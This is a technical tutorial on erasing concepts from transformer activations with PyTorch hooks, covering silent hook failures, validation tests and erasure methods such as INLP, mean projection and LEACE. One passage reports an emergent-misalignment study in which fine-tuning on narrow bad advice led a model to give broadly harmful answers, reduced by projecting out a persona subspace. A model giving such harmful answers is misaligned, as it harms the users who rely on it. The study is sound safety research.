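# Erasing Activations with Hooks and Re-running a Transformer: Method, Pitfalls and Checks

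## What erasing an activation and re-running the model is meant to show

Researchers erase activations in a neural network to find out what information the network uses. An activation is a list of numbers that the network computes between its input and output. The researcher runs the network on some text, edits one activation to remove information about a chosen concept, runs the rest of the network on the edited numbers, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. If the output changes, the researcher infers that the network was using the concept. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

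Erasing an activation takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder because the output can change, or stay the same, for several reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

### How a transformer passes information along

A transformer language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own). Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes a result and adds that result back in. The running vector at each token position, to which every block adds its output, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: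 it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum, which in shortened form is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that stands for the token at the start and each later term is what one block wrote. Whatever layer 3 writes is therefore still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between writes something that cancels it.

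Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between tokens, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. MLPs and normalisation process each token position separately. For each token, attention computes a set of weights over the tokens it may draw on (in a model that predicts the next word, the token itself and those before it) and adds in a weighted mix of information from them. Some hybrid models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also move information between tokens. A concept erased at one token may therefore survive at its neighbours, and a later attention block can bring it back.

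Most current models normalise the vector that each block reads, rescaling it to a standard size. Elhage et al. and Barez et al. both leave this step out of their equations because, for a given input, it does little more than multiply the vector by a constant. But an edit changes that constant. If the edit removes a large component, normalisation scales up the rest, so the next block receives every untouched component at a larger size than it would have without the edit.

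After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$.

### Why a probe is not enough

The older way of looking for a concept inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from an activation $h$, and learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples. To look for part of speech, a researcher collects the residual stream at some layer for many words whose tags (noun, verb, determiner and so on) are known, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, part of speech is linearly decodable at that layer. A bad score is less conclusive, because the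 information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and being linearly decodable.

Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. The researcher adds the probe, which has its own weights, and later layers may not read the vector in the same way. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the concept may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, which is plausible because information stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it.

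Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, add a reason that comes out of the algebra. They consider a probe that predicts a numerical quantity by ordinary least squares, and work along the principal directions of the activations, the axes on which the data are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on a direction $v$ is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2},$$

the covariance of that direction with the target $f$, divided by the direction's own variance. When the activations hardly vary along $v$, the divisor is tiny, and a slight or accidental covariance earns a large weight. Such a probe can predict well while pointing mostly at directions the network ignores. A penalty on large weights adds a constant to the divisor and so limits the damage, but it does not guarantee that the probe finds a direction the network uses. Emneby and colleagues conclude that the right test of use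 is to intervene.

The reasoning behind erasure is that if a model uses part of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse. The usual form of the design comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the context on both sides.

### The clean run and the intervened run

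A version of their question for a model that writes from left to right is whether the model uses part-of-speech information at a certain layer when it predicts the next word. Given "The nurse opened the", a competent model strongly favours nouns and adjectives. This could be because some layer reads from the residual stream that the last word is a determiner, or because the model has learned directly which words tend to follow "the", without using grammatical categories. A probe would find the determiner tag in either case.

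In the clean run, the researcher passes the text through the model and records the output. The intervened run uses the same text.

1. The model computes the residual stream $h_L$ at every token position, up to the chosen layer $L$.
2. A hook replaces $h_L$ with $r(h_L)$. A hook is a function attached to a point in the model that reads or replaces the activation passing through it, and $r$ is the erasure, an edit meant to remove one concept from the activation and leave the rest.
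3. The remaining layers run on the edited vectors and produce new logits.
4. The researcher compares these with the logits of the clean run.

If $g$ denotes all the layers after $L$, the experiment compares $g(h_L)$ with $g(r(h_L))$. In a standard transformer, the later layers receive only $h_L$ as input, so when it is edited at every position, they compute everything from the edited version.

Three measures of the difference are common, and a toy example shows how much their results can diverge. Suppose only three words could come next. In the clean run, their probabilities are 0.70 for "door", 0.20 for "quickly" and 0.10 for "of". After the edit, they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

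Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct word the highest score. "Door" still has the highest score, so accuracy does not change.

The logit difference is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for another, here "door" minus "quickly". It equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. It falls from $\ln(0.70/0.20) \approx 1.25$ to $\ln(0.45/0.35) \approx 0.25$, so the noun has lost most of its advantage.

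KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the whole distribution $P$ of the clean run with the distribution $Q$ of the intervened run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero only when the two are identical, and comes to about 0.13 in the toy case.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to the related technique of copying activations from one run into another, recommends computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Logits add up across components much as the residual stream does, so a small contribution from a component produces a small change in the logit difference. Accuracy can miss that contribution if it doesn't change which of two words the model prefers. Accuracy also can't fall if the model already gets every answer wrong, as Huang (2026) points out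 about the related practice of switching off single components in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* But the logit difference also shrinks when an edit breaks the model as a whole, because all the model's preferences flatten, including the one between "door" and "quickly". KL divergence measures any departure from the clean run's output, including improvements and changes that have no bearing on the question.

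### From "the output changed" to "the model used the concept"

The argument has two premises: the two runs differ only in the edit, and the edit removed information about part of speech. If so, losing that information caused the change in the output, and the model must have been using it in the clean run. Five conditions have to be true for each of these steps to hold.

1. The hook edited the intended tensor, that is, the right array of numbers at the right layer and token positions.
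2. The edit removed the concept, and left no copy that later layers could read.
3. The edit removed little else.
4. The rest of the model ran on the edited vector as it runs on the vectors that ordinary text produces.
5. Later layers neither restored the concept nor masked its loss by adjusting their own outputs.

Elazar and colleagues use "completeness" to mean removing all of the concept and "selectivity" to mean leaving everything else intact. They doubt that an erasure can fully achieve both, because it is unclear whether a network stores part of speech separately from the other information it represents about a word. If part of speech is entangled with the word's meaning, removing all of the part-of-speech information also removes some of the meaning.

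A failure of any one condition, with the other four in place, leaves both kinds of result open to another reading.

| What went wrong | What a large change could mean | What a near-zero change could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hook edited the wrong tensor | The edit damaged something else the model needs | The edit never took effect, or hit numbers that hardly matter to the output |
| Some of the concept remained | The model uses the concept, perhaps more than the result suggests | Later layers read part of speech from what was left |
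| Much else went with the concept | The model missed the other information, such as the identity of the word | The harm from losing the concept and a benefit from losing something else cancelled out |
| Later layers did not run naturally | They broke down on a vector unlike any they normally receive | The strange vector set off a different computation that happened to give the same answer |
| Later layers restored the concept or masked its loss | The concept mattered even more than the result suggests, or the adjustment itself caused part of the change | The model used the concept in the clean run and made up for its absence in the intervened run |

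A large change is most open to doubt when the edit was so destructive that almost any task would have suffered, and a near-zero change when the edit was too weak or the model could reach the answer another way. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives these other routes as a reason to avoid ablation, meaning any edit that removes the contribution of a component or direction, because the model attends to the same information at several tokens and derives a behaviour removed at one position again from another. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, even if that one was producing the answer in the clean run.

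The OR gate also shows that "used" is ambiguous, because a model may use part of speech whenever it is available and still not need it. Erasure tests whether the model needs the concept at that layer, given everything else it can use. So even with a flawless edit, a near-zero change supports only the weaker claim that the model doesn't need the concept there.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out the standard procedure as four questions. Does the model contain the information, such as part of speech? Does it predict worse once the information is removed? Is the drop greater than after removing the same amount of random information? Does performance recover when the researcher supplies the correct tags again? The last two questions help detect an edit that removed too much. An experiment can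 pass all four checks without directly testing whether the later layers ran as they do on ordinary text, or whether they rebuilt part of speech from other clues in the sentence.

Huang ranks claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an effect of intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. A probe can show only decodability, and a change in the output, taken alone, shows only an effect of intervention. When all five conditions hold, erasure supports the claim of a specific causal contribution, namely that part-of-speech information at layer $L$ made a difference to the predicted word on texts like those tested. Other experiments are needed to show the mechanism by which the later layers turn "the last word was a determiner" into a preference for "door".

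## How a hook replaces the residual stream, and how it can fail silently

The first of the five conditions is that the hook edited the intended tensor. A researcher can usually check this with a few direct tests of the code, but most mistakes here raise no error. The model runs, the output looks normal, and the near-zero change looks like evidence that the model doesn't need the concept.

### One intervened pass, step by step

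Most researchers run language models in PyTorch, a programming framework that represents a network as nested modules. The model is a module that contains a module for each layer, and each layer contains modules for attention, the MLP and normalisation. Every module has a `forward` method that computes its output from its input. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls after `forward` finishes, and any value it returns replaces the module's output (PyTorch, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*). A pre-hook runs before `forward` and can replace the input instead (PyTorch, *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*).

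The sketch below erases a set of directions from the residual stream after layer `L`.

```python
def projection_hook(Q, count):           # Q: width x k, orthonormal columns
    def hook(module, args, output):
        is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
        h = output[0] if is_tuple else output    # batch x position x width
        h_new = h - (h @ Q) @ Q.T                # new tensor; h keeps its values
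        count["fired"] += 1
        return (h_new,) + output[1:] if is_tuple else h_new
    return hook

count = {"fired": 0}
handle = model.model.layers[L].register_forward_hook(projection_hook(Q, count))
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        edited_logits = model(**inputs).logits
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The code attaches the hook to layer `L`, whose output is the residual stream after that layer. Registering the hook returns a handle, which the last line uses to remove the hook. When the model runs, the layers up to `L` compute as usual, and PyTorch then passes the hook a tensor with three axes: batch (which text), position (which token) and width (which number in the vector). For eight texts of 20 tokens each, in a model whose vectors hold 5,120 numbers, the tensor is 8 × 20 × 5,120.

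The columns of $Q$ are the directions to erase, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The edit is

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

For a single direction $q = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a vector $h = (2, 1)$, the component of $h$ along $q$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2q$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $q$ is zero. The hook returns the edited tensor, layer `L+1` receives it in place of the original, and the rest of the model runs on it. The `finally` clause removes the hook even if the run crashes.

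*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies this formula at three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with a residual stream of width 5,120. The sketch multiplies by $Q$ and then by $Q^\top$, which avoids building the 5,120 × 5,120 matrix $QQ^\top$.

A module's hooks run only if the program calls the module itself, as in `model(x)`. Calling `model.forward(x)` runs the same forward computation, but PyTorch's source code includes a warning that this call "silently ignores" hooks on that module.

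Some libraries handle part of this bookkeeping. TransformerLens, built for interpretability work, places named modules that do nothing at many points inside a model, so a user can attach a hook to `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` without searching the model's code. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library's `run_with_hooks` function attaches hooks for one pass and then removes them. Hook names differ between the library's older and newer model classes, and the old names work in the newer class only in a compatibility mode.

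### Return values, shared memory and leftover hooks

A hook that returns nothing leaves the module's output unchanged. Without its `return` line, the sketch would still compute `h_new` and add one to the count, but layer `L+1` would receive the original tensor.

A hook can also overwrite values in the existing tensor, as `h[:, :, 0] = 0` does, instead of building a new one. This in-place edit takes effect even if the hook returns nothing, but it also changes every other variable that refers to the same memory. If a recording hook saved the clean residual stream earlier in the pass without copying it, the edit overwrites the saved tensor too, and a comparison of the stream before and after the edit shows no difference. The remedy in the guide to NNsight, another library for reading and editing activations, is to clone the tensor, which copies it to new memory, before editing it.

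Many modules return a tuple. In GPT-2, a layer returns one whose first item is the residual stream, followed by other items such as attention weights. The hook has to edit the first item and return the whole tuple. CounterGen's *Editing the Model*, the manual for a tool that erases directions this way, describes a switch for such layers. Treating a tuple as a tensor usually crashes the program, but the opposite error is silent. If a layer returns a bare tensor, `output[0]` is the first text in the batch, so `output[0][:] = 0` erases only that text's activations. In a batch of eight, the average effect is then about an eighth of its true size.

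Unless the code removes a hook, it keeps acting on every later pass, including the one the researcher takes for the clean run. If the leftover hook applies the same projection as the intervened run, the two runs agree exactly, because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. If it comes from another experiment and erases a different concept, both runs lack that concept, and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. In TransformerLens, the command that clears all hooks leaves those marked as permanent in place unless the user asks to remove them too.

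Projecting out a subspace during training tests what the weights learn without it, whereas projecting it out during generation tests how much a trained model still depends on it. Nadaf did both in a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When Nadaf projected out a "persona" subspace throughout training and removed the hooks before testing, 0.0% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.7% after the same training without the projection. When Nadaf applied the projection only while an already misaligned model was generating text, the rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%.

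Hooks on the same module run in the order they were registered, unless the user puts one first with `prepend=True`. Hooks that apply to all modules run before those on a particular module. A recording hook that runs before the erasure therefore records the unedited tensor. In *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user's recording hook missed an ablation on the same attention module until the user changed the order. The user also expected the ablation to change the attention weights that the module reported, but it did not, because a forward hook runs after the module has finished and cannot change anything the module computed on the way to its output.

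### Which tensor the hook receives

The residual stream has different values before a layer, between the layer's attention and MLP blocks, and after the layer. The value after layer `L` is also the input of layer `L+1`, so a hook on layer `L` and a pre-hook on layer `L+1` act on the same numbers. The middle value is harder to reach because the layer's own code computes it and no module has to return it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits of PyTorch's hooks, which typically give access to a tensor only where it enters or leaves a module.

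Each block reads only a normalised copy of the stream, so a hook on the normalisation module's output removes the concept from that block's input but leaves it in the stream for every later block. A pre-hook on the same module also changes only the block's input if it returns a new tensor, but it changes the stream too if it edits in place and the layer's code keeps the stream in that same tensor.

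A direction that a probe finds in normalised vectors also generally differs from the corresponding direction in the raw residual stream. Standard normalisation divides each vector by its own scale and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Because these weights differ between coordinates, they change the vector's direction.

Jiang (2026) ran into these differences in *Refit the Probe* when comparing transformers with Mamba, a family of models that use state-space layers instead of attention. Jiang trained probes and erased directions in both, and wanted every measurement and edit to act on the stream just after a given layer, before any final normalisation. The standard code for the two families exposes that tensor in different ways.

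For GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, the option that returns all hidden states gives the residual stream before each layer, plus a final entry taken after the final normalisation. A model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, therefore returns 13 entries. The stream after layer 3 is entry 4, since that is what layer 4 receives. The stream after layer 11 is missing, because the last entry is a normalised version of it. An ablation hook at layer 11 edits the layer's raw output, so a researcher who fits a probe to the last entry and then uses this hook to erase the probe's direction is editing a different tensor from the one the probe was fitted to. Jiang gives an example of an analysis at this layer with this mismatch, and concludes that rewording the result cannot repair it.

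A Mamba block returns two tensors, its own output and the residual stream before that output is added. Code that saves only the second tensor records the stream one layer too early. Jiang measured the resulting error as the length of the difference between the saved tensor and the true stream, divided by the length of the true stream. The error was 0.31 in the middle of the model and over 0.90 at either end, including the last layers, where researchers often claim that a concept is easiest to read.

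Jiang solves this by using the same code to read and write the residual stream. The code records the stream after each layer. To intervene, it calculates the block output that would produce the desired stream. If the incoming stream is $s$ and the edited stream should be $h'$, the hook makes the block return $h' - s$, and the model then adds $s$ to get $h'$.

"The last hidden state" of the same model can also mean different tensors in different programs. vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models at high speed, can save the last layer's hidden states too, but according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, these are not normalised.

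### Token positions, generation and the key-value cache

The sketch edits every position in every text. Editing only particular tokens requires finding their positions first. Counting words often gives the wrong positions, because tokenizers split words and may add a special token at the start, and chat formats add markers around each turn.

The edit can also fail silently when a batch contains texts of different lengths. The program adds padding tokens to the shorter texts so that they all fit into one tensor. If the padding goes on the right, `h[:, -1]` selects the real last token of the longest text but a padding token in every shorter one. The model's attention ignores padding, so the edit does nothing for those shorter texts.

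Text generation changes the shape of the tensor that the hook receives. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then runs one pass for each new token. It

stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, so the tensor in each later pass has only one position. The expression `h[:, 5:10]`, which selected tokens 5 to 9 of the prompt, now selects nothing, and Python raises no error. `h[:, -1]`, which selected the last token of the prompt, now selects each new token in turn.

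The timing of the hook also matters because of the cache. Layers after `L` compute their keys and values from the residual stream they receive, so adding or removing the hook later does not change the keys and values already cached.

| Hook active during | Prompt keys and values in layers after `L` | New tokens after layer `L` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt pass and decoding | Edited | Edited |
| Prompt pass only | Edited | Unedited, though they attend to an edited prompt |
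| Decoding only | Clean | Edited, but attention can bring the concept back from the clean prompt |

The last row also describes an intervened run that starts from the clean run's cache. A researcher may do this as a shortcut when both runs use the same prompt, but an engine may also do it automatically. Some engines keep caches between requests and reuse them whenever a new request begins with the same tokens, as the clean and intervened runs do by design. The developers of vLLM explain that a token's hidden state, like its cached key and value, is valid only in the context of the tokens before it. In an erasure experiment, it is also valid only for the edit that was active when the model computed it. Unless the researcher turns off this reuse or clears the cache between runs, the hook may not run on most of the prompt.

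Default settings can cause similar gaps. vLLM's extraction feature saves hidden states only for prompt tokens unless the user also requests those for generated tokens. If a researcher fits an erasure to the prompt states and applies it throughout generation, it also edits generated tokens, which the fit didn't include. In NNsight, a loop over all generation steps with no stated end keeps waiting for another step after the model has finished. The program then skips all the code after the loop, including any edits there, and gives a warning instead of an error.

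Fast engines such as vLLM also combine tokens from several requests into a single pass, so neighbouring rows of the tensor may belong to different users or experimental conditions. *vLLM-Lens* announces an interpretability plugin for vLLM that looks up where each request begins and ends in the combined tensor and edits only the matching slice. When several graphics processors (GPUs) share each layer, they all hold the same copy of the residual stream, so every GPU must apply the edit, but only one needs to record activations.

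### Compiled and fused code

Fast inference engines can save researchers time. In a test by its developers, the *vLLM-Lens* plugin recorded one layer's activations over 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model 8.1 times faster than the standard Hugging Face code. But hooks depend on PyTorch running a model module by module in Python, and engines get much of their speed by avoiding that.

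PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, translates a model into a faster program. It once ignored hooks. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026) explains that the compiler now includes hooks that are in place before compilation, but by default doesn't check for later changes. A hook that the researcher adds after compilation may therefore never run. The compiled program can also keep applying a hook that the researcher has removed, which alters a run that was meant to be clean. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` makes PyTorch check for changes and recompile, but this slows the program somewhat. The researcher can also exempt the hook itself from compilation, as a user did in the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*.

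CUDA graphs go further by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it without running any of the surrounding Python code. *Numerical Errors*, a page in NVIDIA's guide to using CUDA graphs with PyTorch, demonstrates the effect on hooks. The example passes a three-layer model through PyTorch's *torch.cuda.make_graphed_callables*, then registers a hook on each layer and one on the whole model. When the model runs, only the hook on the whole model fires. The function forbids hooks on a module at the time of graphing, so PyTorch accepts hooks on the inner layers only after graphing, when they no longer run.

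A researcher can instead record a graph by hand with the hook already in place. The recording then includes the hook's GPU operations, so every replay applies the edit. The hook's Python code does not run again, so a firing count stops increasing after recording. Any ordinary Python number, such as the strength of the edit, also keeps its recorded value, so an experiment that varies the strength will produce a flat line. Each replay also writes its output to the same memory. If both runs replay one graph and the researcher saves the clean logits without cloning them, the second run overwrites them, and the difference between the runs is zero.

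Fused code combines several steps into one GPU operation without storing the intermediate results. Yu and colleagues found that hooks cannot access attention scores when the model uses FlashAttention, a common fused implementation. Hooks can still access the residual stream because it passes between modules. For erasure experiments on small enough models, running the ordinary uncompiled code is simplest.

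### Testing the hook

Four short tests cover most of these failures if the researcher runs them with the same engine, batch size and generation settings as the real experiment.

An identity hook takes the tensor apart, puts it back together and returns it unchanged, so the logits should match those of the clean run. If they don't, the hook is altering something besides the concept, perhaps by repacking a tuple wrongly or converting numbers to another format. Exact agreement is often achievable. When Yu and colleagues inserted recording points, which copy a tensor without changing it, into a small Qwen3 model running on vLLM, the output was identical to the last bit for most placements. Recording points on the attention block's queries and keys stopped the compiler from fusing operations across them, which changed the output slightly in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. An experiment can't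 reliably detect effects smaller than these numerical differences.

A hook that never runs passes the identity test, so the sketch counts how often the hook fires. As a matched random control, Nadaf projected out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, through the same hooks at the same layers. In this control, 27.5% of answers were misaligned, almost the same as the 27.7% without any edit. A hook that never fired would have given about the same figure, so Nadaf checked that the count was above zero after the first training step and rejected any run in which it was not. Generating 50 new tokens takes one pass over the prompt and 49 decoding passes, so a hook that should be active throughout must fire 50 times. In the clean run, the count must not rise.

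The count shows that the hook ran, but not that its edit reached the next layer. A second hook at the input of layer `L+1` can check this by measuring each vector's component along the erased directions, which must be zero apart from rounding error. This check exposes a missing `return` line, a skipped position or a badly scaled direction. For example, if the vector in $Q$ has length 0.1 instead of 1, the formula removes only 1% of the component, and the experiment looks like an erasure that had no effect. A reading of zero shows that the chosen directions have been removed. Checking whether the concept is also gone requires a refitted probe (a new probe trained on the edited activations).

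The last test is to break the model on purpose by having the hook set the whole residual stream to zero at every position. The output must change drastically. In a standard transformer, two different prompts of the same length must also produce the same predictions, because the later layers have no other source of information about the text. If the predictions still differ, information is bypassing the hook, whether through positions it missed, a cache from an earlier run or, as in Mamba, a second tensor that carries the stream onward.

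An experiment with the GPT-NeoX mismatch would pass all four tests, because the hook does edit the stream and remove the directions it was given. Catching this error requires comparing the tensor the hook receives with the activations used to find the directions, on the same text. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the directions in $Q$ were computed from a different tensor.

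## What it means to erase a concept from an activation

A hook that passes these tests removes exactly the directions the researcher chose. Whether that erases a concept such as part of speech depends on what a classifier can still learn from the edited vectors. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) define erasure for a set of vectors, each with a label such as noun or verb, and a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones. The concept is guarded against that class if no classifier in it can predict the labels from the vectors better than always guessing the most common label. An erasure is a function that turns the original vectors into guarded ones, and a good one changes them as little as possible in other respects.

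Guarding is a property of the whole set of vectors, so one edited vector isn't enough to tell whether the concept is gone. That depends on whether edited nouns still differ from edited verbs.

This separates erasure from three other edits that researchers make with the same hooks. Deleting part of the model, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero, removes everything that head wrote, whether or not it concerns the concept, and keeps what other heads and MLPs wrote about the concept. The other two edits, shrinking a direction and adding a steering vector, act on a direction in the activation, as erasure often does. Suppose nouns have a component of 2 along some direction $v$, and verbs have a component of −2.

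| Edit | Nouns | Verbs | Can a new linear classifier tell them apart along $v$? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | −2 | Yes |
| Halve the component along $v$ | 1 | −1 | Yes, with a weight twice as large |
| Add the steering vector $3v$ | 5 | 1 | Yes, with a threshold of 3 instead of 0 |
| Project out $v$ | 0 | 0 | No |

Halving a component or adding the same steering vector to every activation can change the output a great deal, but neither removes the concept. Halving weakens the component's effect on later layers but keeps all the information. Adding the vector pushes the model towards one value of the concept but doesn't change the distance between noun and verb activations.

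### Finding a direction to remove

The simplest erasure removes one direction $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

This is the projection from the hook sketch, with $v$ as the only column of $Q$. The result is the nearest point to $h$ that has no component along $v$. (Zero is only one of the values a researcher could put in place of the old component.)

The direction $v$ can come from a linear probe. A probe for two classes computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, which depends on $h$ only through its component along $w$. Removing that component gives every vector the same score, $b$, so this probe can no longer distinguish the classes. A new probe may still distinguish them using a different direction.

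*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why this happens so often with support vector machines, the linear classifiers that Ravfogel and colleagues used. A support vector machine is trained to separate two classes by the widest possible gap, so only the points at the edge of each class determine its weights. If most nouns and verbs lie well inside their classes and differ along some other direction, the projection leaves that difference in place.

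The probe can also rely on the wrong feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a concept that correlates with another feature that the model needs for its main task. If the probe relies only on that other feature, projecting out the probe's weights can leave the concept untouched and completely destroy the feature, which no later projection can restore.

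The alternative is to remove the direction given by the difference between the class means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, scaled to length one. Haghighatkhah and colleagues call this method mean projection. Every vector contributes to its class's mean, including those deep inside the class. Removing this direction gives the two classes the same mean, because their means differed only along it. But a few extreme vectors can pull a mean away from most of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a version that uses a kind of median, but it takes too long to compute in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

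### Removing several directions

In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), Ravfogel and colleagues train a new probe after removing a direction. If the new probe still succeeds, they remove its direction too and repeat the process.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For two classes, this removes one direction.
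3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors.
4. Repeat until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

Each new classifier's direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the whole sequence amounts to a single projection. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, an early kind of word representation, using words that the vectors associate with men or women. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds.

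The drawback of INLP is that it removes many directions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes erasure as a game in which one side picks a projection and the other trains the best classifier it can on the result. In each round, INLP only optimizes the classifier, then projects out the directions the classifier uses. The paper gives a linear regression case in which this does not lead to the best projection. The number of directions also grows quickly with the number of classes. To erase 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags from BERT, whose vectors hold 768 numbers, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied 765 projections with INLP and 45 with mean projection. After 765 projections, hardly anything is left in the vector, so we can learn very little about part of speech from re-running the model.

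Mean projection needs so few directions because $k$ class means can differ in at most $k - 1$ independent directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection hid gender in the GloVe vectors from a linear classifier about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

### Why equal class means are enough

Mean projection began as a heuristic. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a concept is linearly erased from a set of vectors if and only if every class has the same mean. The paper calls such vectors linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor $\eta(h) = b + Wh$ of the concept achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. This includes cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training.

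The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. Take any linear predictor and replace every vector with the mean of its class. Since the predictor is linear, its output at the class mean is the average of its outputs over the class, so the replacement can't increase the average loss. In symbols, with $z$ for the concept label,

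$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(h), z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid z],\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + W\mu,\, z)\big].$$

The last step holds when all class means equal the overall mean $\mu$. The predictor then makes the same constant guess, $b + W\mu$, for every vector. So for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

Equal means are also necessary. The best constant guess under cross-entropy has $W = 0$. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class $i$ is $p_i(\mu - \mu_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of vectors in that class, $\mu_i$ is their mean, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. If any class mean differs from the overall mean, the slope is not zero, so a small downhill change to $W$ beats the constant guess.

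The same theorem gives a quick test that doesn't require training a probe. A researcher can check whether the class means are equal or, equivalently, whether every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every label.

The theorem is about loss, but Ravfogel and colleagues defined guarding by accuracy. Accuracy is not a convex loss, and the two definitions can give different results. Suppose three nouns have the values −1, −1 and 2 on some axis, and three verbs have the values 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, so the axis is linearly guarded under the loss definition. But the rule that everything below zero is a noun classifies four of the six words correctly. A probe that minimises cross-entropy would not find this rule, because its best solution is a constant, but a probe chosen for its accuracy might.

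### LEACE

Many edits make the class means equal, including replacing every activation with zeros. Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest one. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the matrix $P$ that minimises the mean squared distance between the edited and original vectors, on condition that the edited vectors have no covariance with the concept. For centred data, this is

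$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Ph - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0,$$

where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between activations and labels. The condition fixes which directions $P$ must send to zero, but not where $P$ sends everything else. An orthogonal projection, such as mean projection, is one way to fill in the rest, and usually not the one that changes the vectors least.

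The solution has a closed form, so LEACE needs no training loop:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{hz}} W\,(h - \mu).$$

Here $W = (\Sigma_{hh}^{1/2})^{+}$ is computed from the covariance of the activations, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse when one exists). $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept after multiplication by $W$. The formula has three steps.

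1. Whiten the centred activations: multiply by $W$, so that all coordinates have variance one and no two correlate.
2. Project out the directions that correlate with the concept in this whitened space.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by $W^{+}$ to restore the original scales and correlations, and add the mean back.

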